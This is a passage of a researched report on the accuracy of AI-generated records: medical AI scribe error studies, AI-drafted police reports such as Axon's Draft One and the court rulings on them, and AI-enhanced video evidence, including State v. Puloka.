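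Others objected that the tests were out of date. Will Falk, a health consultant, told Canadian Healthcare Technology for *Ontario AG finds flaws in AI scribes* (2026) that it was not news that 2024 scribes hallucinated, and that newer systems are better. Henry Li, an emergency physician who helped build a scribe, made a similar point in Glauser's *AI Scribes Move Quickly Into Canadian Care Settings* (2026). They are right that nobody should use the 2024 results as an error rate for today's products. But the census found the same kinds of error, including wrong drugs and invented details, in notes from the summer of 2026. The age of the tests is also irrelevant to the criticism of the scoring, because Supply Ontario had the results when it approved the vendors.

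### Notes from real visits

*Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial in real consultations at the University of California, Davis, in July and August 2024. Thirty-one physicians used an AI scribe for 7,545 notes and rated 356 of the drafts, usually on the day of the visit. They reported omissions in 18 percent of these drafts and hallucinations in 11.5 percent. In 9.3 percent, they reported that the scribe had misattributed or wrongly included something said in the visit. About two-thirds of the rated drafts had no reported problems.

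The physicians had been at the visits, so they could recognize errors that someone with only a transcript might miss. But they relied on memory, which is a weak check for omissions. They had also volunteered to try the scribe, and most rated fewer notes than the researchers had asked for.

Smaller studies give different figures because they count different things. *Eliminating Nonvalue-Added Tasks in Health Care* reports that physicians in an orthopedic clinic gave low marks to 6 of 68 AI-drafted notes (8.8 percent) because of critical inaccuracies. In most of these notes, the scribe had included background words or fragments of conversation. Ha, Choon-Kon-Yune and colleagues (2025) tested six products for primary care in *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes*. All six left out information, but the researchers rated every product's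 notes good or excellent.

Rates per sentence look much lower. In the annotation by 50 doctors, Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, found hallucinations in 1.47 percent of note sentences. The doctors judged 44 percent of these hallucinations serious enough to affect diagnosis or treatment, as *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* recounts. Suppose a note has 20 sentences and each has a 1.47 percent chance of containing a hallucination, independently of the others. The chance that the note has at least one is then:

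1 − (1 − 0.0147)²⁰ ≈ 26 percent

Errors tend to cluster in the same notes, so the true share would probably be lower. But the calculation shows that a vendor could describe the same product as 98.5 percent accurate or as wrong in up to a quarter of its notes.

The studies also differ on which error is most common. Omissions made up 54 to 86 percent of errors in the earlier audits that Fox and colleagues reviewed, but only 23.1 percent in their own census. The strict review probably explains much of this difference. A model can check whether an invented fact appears in the transcript, but deciding whether a missing fact belonged in the note takes judgment, and the models were told to reject anything debatable. The models accepted 24.6 percent of the suspected fabrications and only 6.1 percent of the suspected omissions. When the researchers instead counted the share of notes with an omission,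 they got 15.4 percent, close to the 18 percent that Taylor and colleagues found.

### How accurate are notes that doctors write themselves?

Doctors also forget things, mix up details and copy old mistakes into their notes, so we can't tell from these error rates whether scribes make medical records worse. To find out, researchers need to judge doctors' notes and scribes' notes by the same standard.

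*Assessing the quality of AI-generated clinical notes* (Palm, Manikantan and colleagues, 2025) compared AI and physician notes using recordings of 97 real visits from October 2024. For each visit, a scribe called Suki drafted one note, and a physician in the same specialty wrote another from the recording and transcript. Two clinicians then rated both notes without knowing which was which. They found hallucinations in 31 percent of the AI notes and 20 percent of the physicians' notes. At these rates, a clinic with 20 notes a day would have about six notes with hallucinations if it used the scribe, compared with four if physicians wrote them.

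This 31 percent is close to the census's 31.3 percent only by coincidence, since the two studies counted different things. Subtracting the physicians' 20 percent from the census figure would be a mistake. Palm and colleagues based their result on a single yes-or-no question, and since reviewers reported hallucinations in a fifth of the physicians' notes, they may have counted reasonable inferences as well as inventions. Palm and colleagues also had ties to Suki's maker, which makes their finding that the scribe hallucinated more often fairly credible but is a reason for caution about the results that favored the scribe. The reviewers rated the scribe's notes as more thorough and better organized, and preferred them overall by 47 to 39 percent. The physicians' notes scored higher for accuracy, brevity and consistency, and very slightly higher on average (4.25 against 4.20 out of 5).

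A study by the US Veterans Health Administration was much less favorable to scribes. According to the University of Washington's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026), 11 scribes and 18 clinicians wrote notes from recordings of five simulated visits, and 30 raters scored the notes without knowing who or what had written them. The clinicians' notes scored higher for all five visits, and on both accuracy and thoroughness. In one case the gap was 23 points on a 50-point scale, according to epocrates' *AI ambient dictation falls short of human notes in primary care* (2026). Some of the recordings were deliberately difficult. Two had accented speech, one had background noise, and in another the patient and clinician wore masks, according to NEJM Clinician. The Hospitalist reports that the scribes did worst with the noise and the masks, so part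 of the gap is probably due to errors in recognizing speech rather than in writing the notes.

In both studies, the human writers worked from a recording and knew that their task was to write the note. Doctors in busy clinics write from memory between patients, so ordinary notes are probably worse than these. The closest thing to a comparison with everyday notes is a small outpatient trial, *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology*, which had both a clinician's note and an AI note for 18 appointments. The AI notes scored higher overall, 37.1 against 34.6 out of 40, mainly because they were more thorough and better organized. They scored slightly lower for accuracy, 4.67 against 4.83 out of 5, but with 18 pairs that difference could easily be chance.

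All three studies used versions of the same questionnaire, the PDQI-9, on which raters score a note's accuracy, thoroughness, organization and other qualities. A note can score well and still contain invented details. *Artificial Intelligence (AI) – Powered Documentation Systems in Healthcare* describes an early experiment in which ChatGPT's notes scored higher than notes people had typed or dictated, although 4 of its 11 notes contained fictitious details. Raters can also disagree. Fox and colleagues cite a study of 220 emergency department notes in which two raters' scores barely agreed, with a correlation of only 0.07. Small differences in score therefore mean little, but disagreement between raters does not easily explain a gap of 23 points.

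No study here compared a doctor's usual notes with the same doctor's signed AI notes on a large number of real visits, which is the comparison a clinic would most want to see before buying a scribe.

### What is known about harm to patients

Researchers have mostly measured the potential harm from errors rather than the actual harm. In the study by Taylor and colleagues, physicians rated each error by the risk to the patient if nobody corrected it. They found an error with a risk of serious harm in 5.3 percent of drafts, which would be about one draft a day for the clinic with 20 notes. One draft had an incorrect instruction for a patient with ankle pain to start taking aspirin. Another wrongly stated that the patient had diabetes. These errors were in drafts, and physicians had to notice them to report them.

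Fox and colleagues classed 476 of 617 findings, about three-quarters, as critical, meaning that the error would plausibly change a patient's care or safety. They had already removed most of the minor errors, so this share does not apply to all scribe errors.

Errors also occur in routine care. In a randomized trial of two scribes, both continued to produce clinically significant inaccuracies (Cheng, 2026, *Artificial intelligence (AI) scribes showed mixed effects on documentation time*). Healthwatch England, which represents patients, found that scribes used in the National Health Service got drug names and diagnoses wrong (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records*). Neither finding includes the number of injured patients, and none of the audits tracked what happened to patients.

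Counting how often these errors harm patients would be difficult. An invented aspirin allergy may have no effect until the patient has a heart attack, perhaps years later and in another hospital. The doctor who then withholds aspirin would be following the record correctly and would have no reason to suspect the scribe.

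## What happens when machine-made transcripts become police and court records?

Police officers now use software that, much like a doctor's AI scribe, turns the recording of an encounter into a draft report, which the officer edits and signs. Axios reported in *How AI turned a Utah police officer into a frog* (2026) that departments from San Francisco to Georgia were trying such tools. People can lose their freedom because of errors in these reports. Ferguson (2025) points out in *Generative Suspicion and the Risks of AI-Assisted Police Reports* that a police report is often the only official account of an incident, and that it influences whether a judge finds probable cause (enough reason to believe that the person committed a crime), whether the person stays in jail before trial, and what plea bargain they are offered.

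The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, says the most popular of these products is Draft One. Its maker, Axon, also sells Tasers and body cameras.

### How Draft One writes a report

Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2026) describes each step. When an officer stops recording, the body camera's audio uploads automatically and a speech-to-text model transcribes it. About five minutes later, the officer can ask for a draft. They choose the recording, enter the type of incident, the severity of the charge and whether they arrested anyone, and pick a length of roughly 200 to 800 words. The software then suggests details to add, which the officer can type or dictate.

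A language model, which EFF identifies as a variant of ChatGPT, turns this material into a narrative. By default, it writes in the first person as the officer. Fair and Just Prosecution's *AI Generated Police Reports* (2025) notes that vendors of such tools do not let police see how the software selects the key details.

Draft One does not use the video, so it has no information about an injury or an open bottle unless somebody mentions it. According to EFF, a deputy police chief told reporters after a trial of the software in Anchorage that the camera can't pick up what officers saw but didn't say. Axon therefore advises officers to describe aloud what they see while at the scene. Where the transcript lacks something the narrative needs, the draft has a bracketed gap marked "INSERT", which the officer must fill or delete before submitting the report.

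After editing the draft, the officer signs it by typing their name under a statement that they have reviewed the report, that it matches their memory and that they are willing to testify to its accuracy. If the department keeps its reports in another company's system, the officer then copies the text there. Officers can copy up to half of a draft in small pieces before the software asks for this signature.

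By default, Axon blocks the use of Draft One for felonies and arrests, but departments can lift both restrictions. Another default makes drafts harder to check, because officers in any newly created user role can read transcripts and generate drafts but cannot play the recording until an administrator allows it.

### What EFF found in 2025

In the spring of 2025, EFF requested records from dozens of police agencies that it believed were using Draft One, and it studied Axon's manuals. Its main finding was that Draft One did not keep a draft after the officer had copied the text and closed the window. Nobody could later compare the draft with the signed report, so EFF concluded that it was often impossible to tell which passages the model wrote and which the officer wrote.

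This matters most when a sentence depends on interpretation. EFF gives the example of a person who says "yeah" throughout a conversation to show they are listening. A report could present this as agreement, or even a confession. A defense lawyer who had the recording could dispute that reading, but could not find out whether it came from the officer or the model.

Some departments could not tell which of their reports had involved AI. Police in Lafayette, Indiana, told EFF that they had no way to list them. The Palm Beach County Sheriff's Office in Florida requires a disclosure at the end of each AI-assisted report, so its staff searched for "Draft One" and found more than 3,000 reports from December 2024 to March 2025. Axon had kept track, though, and exported the list from its own data when police in Frederick, Colorado, struggled to answer a journalist's request.

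EFF opposes AI-written police reports altogether, and it makes the strong claim that Axon deliberately designed the product to avoid accountability. But an Axon product manager said much the same about the missing drafts in a recorded discussion. The company did not store them "by design", he said, because "the last thing we want to do is create more disclosure headaches" for police and prosecutors.

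### Axon's reply and later changes

In a statement quoted in *Cops’ favorite AI tool automatically deletes evidence of when AI was used*, Axon replied that Draft One follows the normal way of writing police reports, in which departments save the final, approved version but not the edits that led to it. Axon added that a permanent audit trail records every use of the product and that reports carry a disclaimer by default.

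When a model writes the first draft of a police report, that draft is the best evidence of what the model contributed. A sentence that an officer types and then deletes is different, because the final report is still entirely the officer's work. The audit trail shows that an officer requested a draft but not what it contained. Departments can also turn the disclaimer off, and Frederick did, according to EFF's guide to requesting these records.

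After California passed a law requiring police to keep first drafts, Axon has since announced an option to retain them, starting in December 2025. The option is available only in the United States and is off by default. When turned on, it saves the model's original draft but none of the officer's intermediate edits. Anyone with access to both the original and the final report can then see what changed. The May 2026 guide also describes a department-wide report on Draft One use, a feature EFF had not found in the earlier manuals.

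The saved drafts are also less informative because the model works the officer's typed and dictated details into the narrative, and Axon does not store those details separately. If a saved draft contains a fact that is missing from the transcript, the officer may have supplied it or the model may have invented it. Departments can even let officers generate a draft without any recording, which leaves neither a recording nor the officer's notes to check it against.

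Axon can also learn from officers' corrections. Its *Edit Analysis for Draft One* (2025) describes a program in which a language model compares drafts with the submitted reports and summarizes what officers changed. Agencies can leave the program. The summaries would reveal a mistake only if an officer had corrected it.

### The frog in Heber City

In December 2025, police in Heber City, Utah, were testing Draft One and a rival product, Code Four, when a draft report said that an officer had turned into a frog. Sergeant Rick Keel explained that the Disney film *The Princess and the Frog* had been playing in the background and the software had picked up the dialogue. WDBO names Draft One as the product responsible, but FOX 13's *How Utah police departments are using AI to keep streets safer* does not say which it was, so this is uncertain.

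The frog came from film dialogue in the recording, so it was not a hallucination in the strict sense. The speech-to-text model may have transcribed every word correctly. The language model then treated the dialogue as part of the incident, presumably because nothing in the transcript showed that it came from a screen. Checking the report against the transcript would not reliably catch such errors, because the transcript contains the dialogue too.

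In this case, the error was so absurd that nobody needed to check anything to know the report was wrong. Errors like this are embarrassing, but they prompt officers to read more carefully. If the film had instead been a crime drama in which a character said there was a gun in the car, the draft could have attributed that statement to a man at the scene. A supervisor or judge would have had no reason to doubt it, and it could have become a reason to charge somebody. The officer would have caught the error only by remembering who had spoken or by replaying the video.

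Prosecutors in King County, Washington, which includes Seattle, have seen a plausible error of this kind. According to a memo that GeekWire published, an "otherwise excellent report" mentioned an officer who had not been at the scene. The sentence would have looked normal to anyone who didn't remember who was there.

Axon offers departments a setting that inserts obvious errors into drafts to make sure officers read them. One of its examples is a spy network of highly trained squirrels. Officers cannot submit the report until they remove the planted errors. This is a reasonable way to catch officers who don't read the draft at all, but they can find these errors without remembering anything about the incident. To notice a less obvious error, such as the absent officer, they would have to compare the draft with their memory or the recording.

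Keel said the software saved him six to eight hours a week, but that is one officer's impression. The ACLU, a civil liberties group that opposes these products, reports that an early controlled study of Draft One found no time savings. Any saving also depends on how carefully officers review the drafts, because replaying a recording takes time.

### Are AI-assisted reports less accurate?

The best independent evidence comes from Adams and colleagues, who asked 92 police supervisors to rate 80 reports from a randomized trial without knowing which ones involved AI. The supervisors had been approving reports for an average of 22 years. According to the ACLU, officers had used Draft One for 20 of the reports. Overall ratings did not differ reliably between the AI-assisted reports and the others, but the supervisors rated the AI-assisted reports lower for accuracy, by enough to move a typical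 report from the 50th percentile to about the 36th.

The result for accuracy had a p-value of 0.038. In other words, if AI made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 4 percent of the time. The researchers compared six qualities, though, which gave chance six opportunities to produce such a gap. They also point out that all six estimates were worse for AI. If each were an independent coin toss, the probability that all six would point the same way is:

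2 × (1/2)⁶ ≈ 3.1 percent

But they are not independent, because a supervisor who dislikes a report will probably mark it down on several qualities at once. The study therefore gives good reason to suspect that AI-assisted reports are less accurate, but the finding needs to be replicated.

The ratings also measure how accurate a report seemed to an experienced reader, so a report containing a false but plausible sentence could score well. The supervisors could not tell which reports involved AI, and approved about 22 percent of the reports in each group. A prosecutor or judge with less experience of police reports is unlikely to be better at spotting AI from the text alone.

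Axon's own *Draft One Double Blind Study* was more favorable. Twenty-four outside experts each reviewed ten narratives, with two reviews per narrative, for a total of 120 narratives. According to Axon's summary, Draft One's narratives scored significantly better for terminology and coherence and about the same for completeness, neutrality and objectivity. The summary does not mention accuracy, the quality that matters most here.

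Neither study shows how often these reports contain false statements. To find out, researchers would have to compare signed reports with the body-camera footage, much as Fox and colleagues compared medical notes with transcripts of the consultations.

### What prosecutors and judges have done

In the King County memo, sent to local police in September 2024, chief deputy prosecutor Daniel Clark said the office would not accept any report narrative written with the help of AI. He was particularly worried that an officer who had sworn that a report was accurate might learn on the witness stand that it was wrong. If the officer then blamed the AI, there would be no draft to prove it. American prosecutors must tell the defense about evidence that damages a police witness's credibility, so even in later cases they might have to disclose the officer's honest oversight.

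A saved first draft would now help such an officer show where the mistake came from. It would not address Clark's other objection, that officers will miss small errors when they have a lot to review before a deadline.

A ban also depends on officers admitting that they used AI. Axios' *Seattle watchdog urges police to set AI policy* (2025) describes an August 2024 complaint that a Seattle police sergeant had used ChatGPT, Grammarly and other tools to help write internal reports. The sergeant acknowledged using AI, and the department had no AI policy of its own at the time. ChatGPT and Grammarly are not police products, so Axon's audit trail would not show their use.

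Other prosecutors have been less strict. In Michigan, a small but growing number of departments use AI for reports, and the Wayne County prosecutor warned them to "be cautious" (Jones, 2026, *Michigan officers turn to AI for police reports*). EFF found that the district attorney in Santa Clara County, California, suggested that police include a disclosure whenever they use Draft One.

On October 29, 2026, a state trooper in Maricopa County, Arizona, which includes Phoenix, arrested a driver on charges including drunk driving. The trooper reported that the car had been going more than 100 miles an hour and that the driver's breath smelled of alcohol. The report ended with a disclosure that the trooper had used Truleo AI and that all the facts came from the trooper. Court commissioner Daniel Fenzel wrote that he was "unable to meaningfully weigh" whether AI had written the allegations, found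 no probable cause and released the driver. Henderson (2026), in *Judge releases DUI suspect after reading AI-assisted police report disclosure*, adds that the driver then missed his November 12 trial date.

Nobody showed that the AI had made a mistake in this case, but the commissioner had no way to find out what the model had contributed. He would probably never have asked without the disclosure, so the ruling also gives officers a reason to omit it.

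The county attorney's office, which prosecutes these cases, emailed police agencies about such disclosures on November 10. *MCAO warns law enforcement about AI use in police narratives* (Grigg, 2026) made the email public two weeks later. Focal News' *Maricopa County Attorney's Office Issues AI Disclosure Guidance* (2026) reports that the office admitted it did not yet know exactly what judges expected, but offered a template. Officers who use the template state that AI served "solely as an administrative writing aid" for grammar, organization, formatting and clarity, and that all facts came from their own investigation.

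This wording could be accurate for an officer who writes a report and uses a program to tidy it, but it is hard to reconcile with Draft One, which writes the first version from a transcript and selects what to include. An officer who used Draft One and signed the template might be making a false statement about how they wrote the report. The template also has the main weakness of the trooper's disclosure, since the court gets an assurance that the officer supplied the facts but cannot see which words came from the model.

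A second case involved Draft One itself. On November 12, police in Gilbert, a town in the same county, arrested a woman after a domestic disturbance in which she allegedly held a knife in front of a relative's face. Fenzel found no probable cause for the felony charge of aggravated assault, mainly because, according to the report, she had made no specific threats and had not moved toward the relative. He allowed the lesser charges to proceed, but wrote that the evidence carried limited weight because the report gave so little information about how much AI had contributed.

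An inaccurate AI-assisted report may also have reached a federal court. In a footnote to an opinion, US District Judge Sarah Ellis wrote that an immigration agent had reportedly asked ChatGPT to write a use-of-force report from a short description and several photographs. Ellis suggested that this might explain why such reports were inaccurate, but did not trace a particular error to the model. Some experts quoted in My Rewind 93.5's *Judge's footnote on immigration agents using AI raises accuracy and privacy concerns* were also worried about the use of photographs. Companies that sell these tools to police mostly limit them to audio, saying that programs using images do not yet work well enough.

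### Court transcripts, covert recordings, asylum interviews and social-work notes

Speech-to-text models can introduce the same errors into other legal records. The error rates for police reports and medical notes do not apply to those records, because the recordings, the checks, and the people who would know that a model was involved are different.

In a deposition, a witness gives sworn testimony before trial, usually with lawyers for both sides present. If a transcription company uses a model, its staff know, and the lawyers can ask. The witness may not know, but would probably recognize an invented answer. In US federal cases, the witness can also ask to review the transcript and list changes. Even more people hear testimony given in a courtroom. An appeal judge who reads either transcript years later did not hear the testimony and may not know that a model was used.

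Covert recordings are probably the hardest to transcribe. A microphone hidden in a car may pick up faint, overlapping voices and engine noise. Models are more likely to invent words when there is noise or a long gap in speech. The investigator who ran the software knows it was used, but the defense and the jury may see only a typed transcript. Playing the recording in court is an imperfect check, because people who have just read a suggested wording may hear it in unclear audio. The suspect may remember what was said, but has an obvious motive to dispute the transcript.

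An asylum interview often involves an interpreter, so the recording switches between two languages, which some models handle badly. A related problem arises with Draft One, which supports only English. Axon tells officers in the product's guide to translate aloud, so the draft depends on the officer's translation of what the person said. In an asylum case, the interviewing official would know about the model, but the applicant might not, and might be unable to read the transcript. A wrong date could later look like a contradiction in the applicant's story, and an appeal judge would have no reason to suspect a transcription error by the software unless the authorities had disclosed its use.

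Social workers can use an AI scribe on home visits, much as doctors do in clinics, and their notes can become evidence when a family court decides where a child will live. The social worker knows that a model drafted the note, but the parent knows only if someone tells them, and the judge sees an account signed by a professional. Some errors found in medical notes would be especially damaging here, such as attributing a statement to the wrong person or recording a plan as something that has already happened. If a parent denied making a statement and there was no audio to check, the court might well believe the social worker's record.

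## What do enhancement models add to a picture, and have courts accepted the result?

An *enhancement model* sharpens or enlarges a picture by predicting detail that the original did not record. The new detail may be right, but it comes from patterns in the model's training pictures, not from the scene. In the leading case, *State v. Puloka* (2024), a judge in Washington state kept an AI-enhanced video from the jury. *When AI Invents the Pixels*, Resch's guide for defense lawyers, reports that no published US decision had approved such a video as trial evidence by December 2025. In *Puloka*, the defense told the court that it had used AI, but someone who isn't told that a picture was enhanced may have no reason to object to it.

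### Two ways to enlarge a picture

A digital picture is a grid of pixels, each stored as numbers for brightness and color. To enlarge it, software has to fill positions where the camera recorded nothing. Traditional methods calculate the missing numbers from nearby pixels by a fixed rule. Suppose two neighboring pixels have a brightness of 0 (black) and 100 (gray), and someone doubles the width of the picture. The *nearest neighbor* method copies each pixel, which gives 0, 0, 100, 100. The *bilinear* method averages the two, with more weight on the closer one, and gives 0, 25, 75, 100. The *bicubic* method works similarly but uses more of the surrounding pixels.

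Forensic analysts have used all three methods for decades and can reproduce the results in different programs, according to testimony summarized in Casebriefs' *State v. Puloka*. The enlarged picture looks blocky or soft, which is useful because viewers can see how little the camera captured.

An enhancement model learns from a large number of pictures what sharp detail usually looks like. Given a blurred picture, it fills in detail typical of such a scene. Many of these models are trained partly to produce pictures that another program cannot tell from real photographs, so their output tends to look like a good photograph even when the original contained too little information to make one.

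### Why the lost detail cannot be recovered

If a camera averages every 2-by-2 block of pixels into one, different blocks can produce the same pixel. A block with 0, 100 in the top row and 100, 0 in the bottom row becomes a single pixel of 50, and so does a block with those rows swapped. If brightness runs in whole numbers from 0 to 255, 1,373,701 different blocks average exactly 50, and the resulting pixel doesn't show which of them the camera averaged.

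Nearest neighbor turns the 50 into four pixels of 50, a flat gray. An enhancement model will often return one of the patterns, because real photographs have edges and flat gray looks like blur. Suppose only the two patterns above are possible, they are equally likely, and the rest of the picture doesn't help. A common way to score the result is to square the error in each pixel and take the average:

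| Output | Error if the first pattern was there | Error if the second pattern was there | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat gray | 2,500 | 2,500 | 2,500 |
| First pattern | 0 | 10,000 | 5,000 |

The sharp output is perfect half the time, but its average error is twice as large. When it is wrong, every pixel is wrong, yet the picture looks as convincing as a correct one.

Researchers proved a related and more general limit in a 2024 study at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference. As Resch describes it, the more realistic a restoration model's output looks, the greater its minimum uncertainty about the original. Perfectly realistic output requires at least twice the uncertainty inherent in the task. The proof doesn't show how often a particular product gets a face wrong, but it means developers can't solve the problem just by making the pictures look better.

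Real pictures are easier than this example in one way, because the surrounding pixels contain clues. Video can also help, because if the camera moves slightly, each frame records a sign or a face from a slightly different position, and software can combine the frames. But this only recovers detail that at least one frame recorded in some form. Where there are no clues, the model fills in what was typical in its training pictures, much as Whisper produces typical phrases when nobody is speaking.

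If a blurred character on a number plate could be an 8 or a B, ordinary enlargement leaves a smudge, and an investigator knows that it is unreadable. An enhancement model may return a crisp 8. Suppose a model gets each character right 95 percent of the time, and its errors are independent. It would get all seven characters of a plate right about 70 percent of the time (0.95⁷). In the other 30 percent of cases, it would produce a clear picture of the wrong plate, which could belong to somebody else's car.

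A model that fills in typical details will often get a face wrong. A scar that shows up as one dark pixel looks much like camera noise, so the model may well smooth it away, even though the scar could be the one feature that distinguishes a suspect from thousands of other people. Resch adds that a model trained mostly on some groups of people will reproduce that bias in its predictions.

Developers can measure these errors by taking sharp pictures of known faces and plates, degrading them, running the model and comparing the output with the originals. The results would be useful in court only if the test pictures resembled the footage in the case in lighting, resolution and motion blur. According to Resch, most enhancement tools sold to consumers have never been tested this way for forensic use.

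### *State v. Puloka*

The case began with a 2021 shooting outside a sports bar in Des Moines, a city near Seattle. Three people died and three others were hurt, according to KING 5's *Judge blocks use of AI-enhanced video in Des Moines*. Prosecutors charged Joshua Puloka with three counts of murder, and he claimed self-defense. A bystander had filmed about ten seconds of the shooting on an iPhone and shared the video on Snapchat. The defense said the video would show Puloka trying to calm the situation before he had to shoot. The original was already in evidence but blurry, so the defense also wanted the jury to see an enhanced version.

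Brian Racherbaeumer, a defense expert, had made this version with the commercial program Topaz Video AI and then processed it in Adobe Premiere Pro. He testified that the original had low resolution, motion blur and "blocky" edges, and that Topaz added sharpness and smoothed the edges. He had worked with video since 1993 as a videographer and filmmaker, and he acknowledged that he had no forensic training. He did not know what videos the model had been trained on or whether it used generative AI, and he agreed that its algorithms were "opaque and proprietary". Topaz had been on sale for about three years, but he could not say whether forensic analysts used it, according to Expert Witness Profiler's *Washington Court Rules against Admitting AI-Enhanced Video as Evidence* (2024).

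The prosecution's expert, Grant Fredericks, is a certified forensic video analyst who teaches at the FBI National Academy. He testified that about half of his court appearances over the previous ten years had been for the defense, so it would be hard to dismiss him as a habitual prosecution witness. He made several objections to the enhanced video.

The best-known point is that Topaz had increased the number of pixels about sixteenfold. If the picture became four times as wide and four times as tall, then 15 of every 16 pixels had no counterpart in the original. Bicubic enlargement to the same size would have added just as many. However, an analyst can recalculate every pixel of a bicubic enlargement and explain it to a jury, whereas Fredericks said that no forensic video expert had reviewed Topaz's method.

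His other objections were that Topaz had added information that was not in the original, removed information that was, changed the shape and color of objects, and removed traces of how the phone had compressed the video. Compressed video stores some frames whole and others mainly as changes from the frames around them, so even an unaltered clip can show part of a scene that the software carried over from an earlier or later moment. Analysts use the compression traces to work out which parts they can trust. They could not do this with the enhanced version, which is why Fredericks said that accepted forensic analysis had become impossible.

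Judge Leroy McCullough ruled on March 29, 2024. Under Washington's *Frye* test, named after a 1923 federal case, a new scientific method must be generally accepted in the relevant scientific community. Greenberg Traurig's *Washington Court Rejects Novel Use of AI-Enhanced Video in Trial* explains that the defense had to show this acceptance because enhancing trial video with AI was a new technique.

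The result depended on which community's acceptance counted. Film and video producers use Topaz widely, but McCullough decided that the relevant community was forensic video analysts. They had not peer-reviewed the tool, could not reproduce its results and did not generally accept it. The defense also had no appeal decision, publication or validation test in its favor. This seems the right choice of experts, because the jury needed to know whether the picture was still accurate, not whether a filmmaker would think it looked better.

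McCullough also excluded the video under two other state rules. One requires expert evidence to be reliable and helpful. The other lets a judge exclude evidence whose risk of unfair prejudice substantially outweighs its value. He wrote that the enhanced video "does not show with integrity what actually happened" and instead shows what the model "thinks" should be shown. SiliconANGLE's *US judge rules video evidence enhanced by AI is not admissible* (2024) quotes him as saying that admitting it would "lead to a confusion of the issues and a muddling of eyewitness testimony". He also feared a long trial within a trial about how the model worked.

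Both sides used the original video at trial, and the defense still had another expert who could base his testimony on it. The jury convicted Puloka in May 2024, and he was sentenced in June to life without parole. This does not show whether the enhanced video would have changed the verdict.

### The case for letting juries see enhanced video

If a court excludes an enhanced video, jurors will still guess what the blurry original shows. They may have strong expectations about who was holding a weapon, and a well-tested model could conceivably guess better than they do. But jurors watching a blurry video know that they are guessing, while nothing in a sharp, enhanced video shows them that a model guessed. A model would have to be considerably more accurate than jurors to make up for this.

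Duane Morris' *Artificial . . . evidence?* suggests that a court might decide differently if there were no usable original and the expert could explain the tool better. The point about the expert is persuasive, because Racherbaeumer could not answer basic questions about Topaz. The ruling is therefore a poor guide to how a judge would treat a tool with published error rates and a witness who understood it. The point about the original is weaker, because although an unusable original makes enhancement more necessary, the model must also invent more of the picture, and there is nothing to check the result against.

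Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told KING 5 that such video should serve as a visual aid, like the reconstructions that lawyers use to show how a car accident might have happened. This would let the defense illustrate its account without presenting the output as a recording. But unlike an accident animation, an enhanced video looks like better footage of the event. Resch points out that even a visual aid has to represent the facts fairly, which is difficult for a video with invented details. If judges allowed an enhanced video, they would at least need to show the original beside it and tell the jury which one the camera recorded.

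*Court Excludes AI-Enhanced Videos from Trial Evidence* (Newman, 2024) reports that leaders of the American Bar Association's litigation section supported the *Puloka* ruling but expect that courts may accept similar technology as it improves. This seems likely for tools that pass independent tests, but it is harder to see how any improvement could justify relying on a detail that the original contains no evidence for.

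The ruling also applies only to what a jury sees. Detectives could use a sharpened image of a number plate to choose which car owner to question and never offer the image as evidence. This may do little harm if they treat the image as a tip and then find independent evidence. But if a witness has seen a sharpened image of a face before identifying a suspect, excluding the image later will not undo its effect on the witness's memory.

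### Later rulings on AI and video

*Puloka* is a trial-court ruling, so other judges don't have to follow it. Two appeal decisions from the fall of 2026 concern other uses of AI, but they help show how courts might handle an enhanced picture.

On September 30, an Arizona appeals court threw out the sentence of Gabriel Horcasitas, who had killed another driver, Christopher Pelkey, in a road-rage shooting in 2021. The court upheld his manslaughter conviction but ordered a new sentencing hearing. Pelkey's family had used AI to make a video in which a likeness of him spoke at the original hearing, and *Arizona appeals court throws out sentence* (Bontke, 2026) reports that the judge relied on it. Everyone knew that AI had made the video, since Pelkey was dead, but it still affected the result enough for the appeals court to step in. Labeling an artificial picture may therefore not be enough to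 stop people from giving it too much weight.

The other decision, *State v. Amyda*, shows how little evidence a party needs to have a video admitted. The Iowa Supreme Court upheld a sexual abuse conviction based partly on a video that police could not trace to a device. According to *Claiming deepfake was not enough to get video evidence suppressed* (Brown, 2026), the victim recognized her bedroom, her clothing and a distinctive tattoo on the defendant's hand. The court held that this was enough for a jury to find the video genuine. The defense had pointed to well-known deepfakes (realistic fakes made with AI) but had no evidence that anyone had altered this video.

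The decision is reasonable, since a defendant could otherwise challenge any recording by mentioning that deepfakes exist. Nothing suggests that the video in *Amyda* was enhanced. But the same reasoning would work less well for a sharpened video, because a model can change small details in a recording of a real room and real people. Resch lists tattoos among the details that enhancement models tend to change from one frame to the next. A witness who recognizes the scene as a whole can honestly confirm that the video is genuine without noticing that a model redrew a hand.

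The Iowa court also considered whether the prosecution could use a copy. American courts generally accept a duplicate unless there is a genuine question about the original. Resch advises defense lawyers to argue that an AI-enhanced video is not a duplicate, because the federal definition requires a copy that "accurately reproduces the original". If a judge agrees, the party offering the video must show that the enhancement was reliable. This is a strong argument, but a lawyer can make it only after learning that the video was enhanced.

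### A police photo and the pictures of Alex Pretti

Outside court, no judge checks a picture before the public sees it. In the summer of 2025, police in Westbrook, Maine, posted a photo of seized drugs on Facebook. An officer had asked ChatGPT only to add the department's patch to the photo, according to Womack's *Maine PD apologizes after posting AI-edited drug bust photos on social media*. PetaPixel's *Cops Use ChatGPT to Edit Drugs Bust Photo, Goes Horribly Wrong* (2025) reports that the program altered the entire picture, garbling the writing on the packaging and obscuring or removing some items.

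Followers noticed the strange text and an unnatural sheen, and the department at first denied that AI had made the image. The Sun Journal reports that its leaders had assumed the gibberish was on the packaging itself, which they said is common for drug packaging. The original image showed ordinary English. Two days after the first post, the department deleted its posts, admitted the alteration and published the original, according to KEYT.

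The police missed the changes even though they had seized the drugs, taken the photo and kept the original, and knew that the officer had used an app. When other people pointed the changes out, the police even came up with an innocent explanation. As with the frog in the Utah police report, people noticed the error because it was conspicuous; image models at the time were bad at text. The reports concern a social media post, not a picture used in court, but an officer could easily make the same mistake with a photo for a case file.

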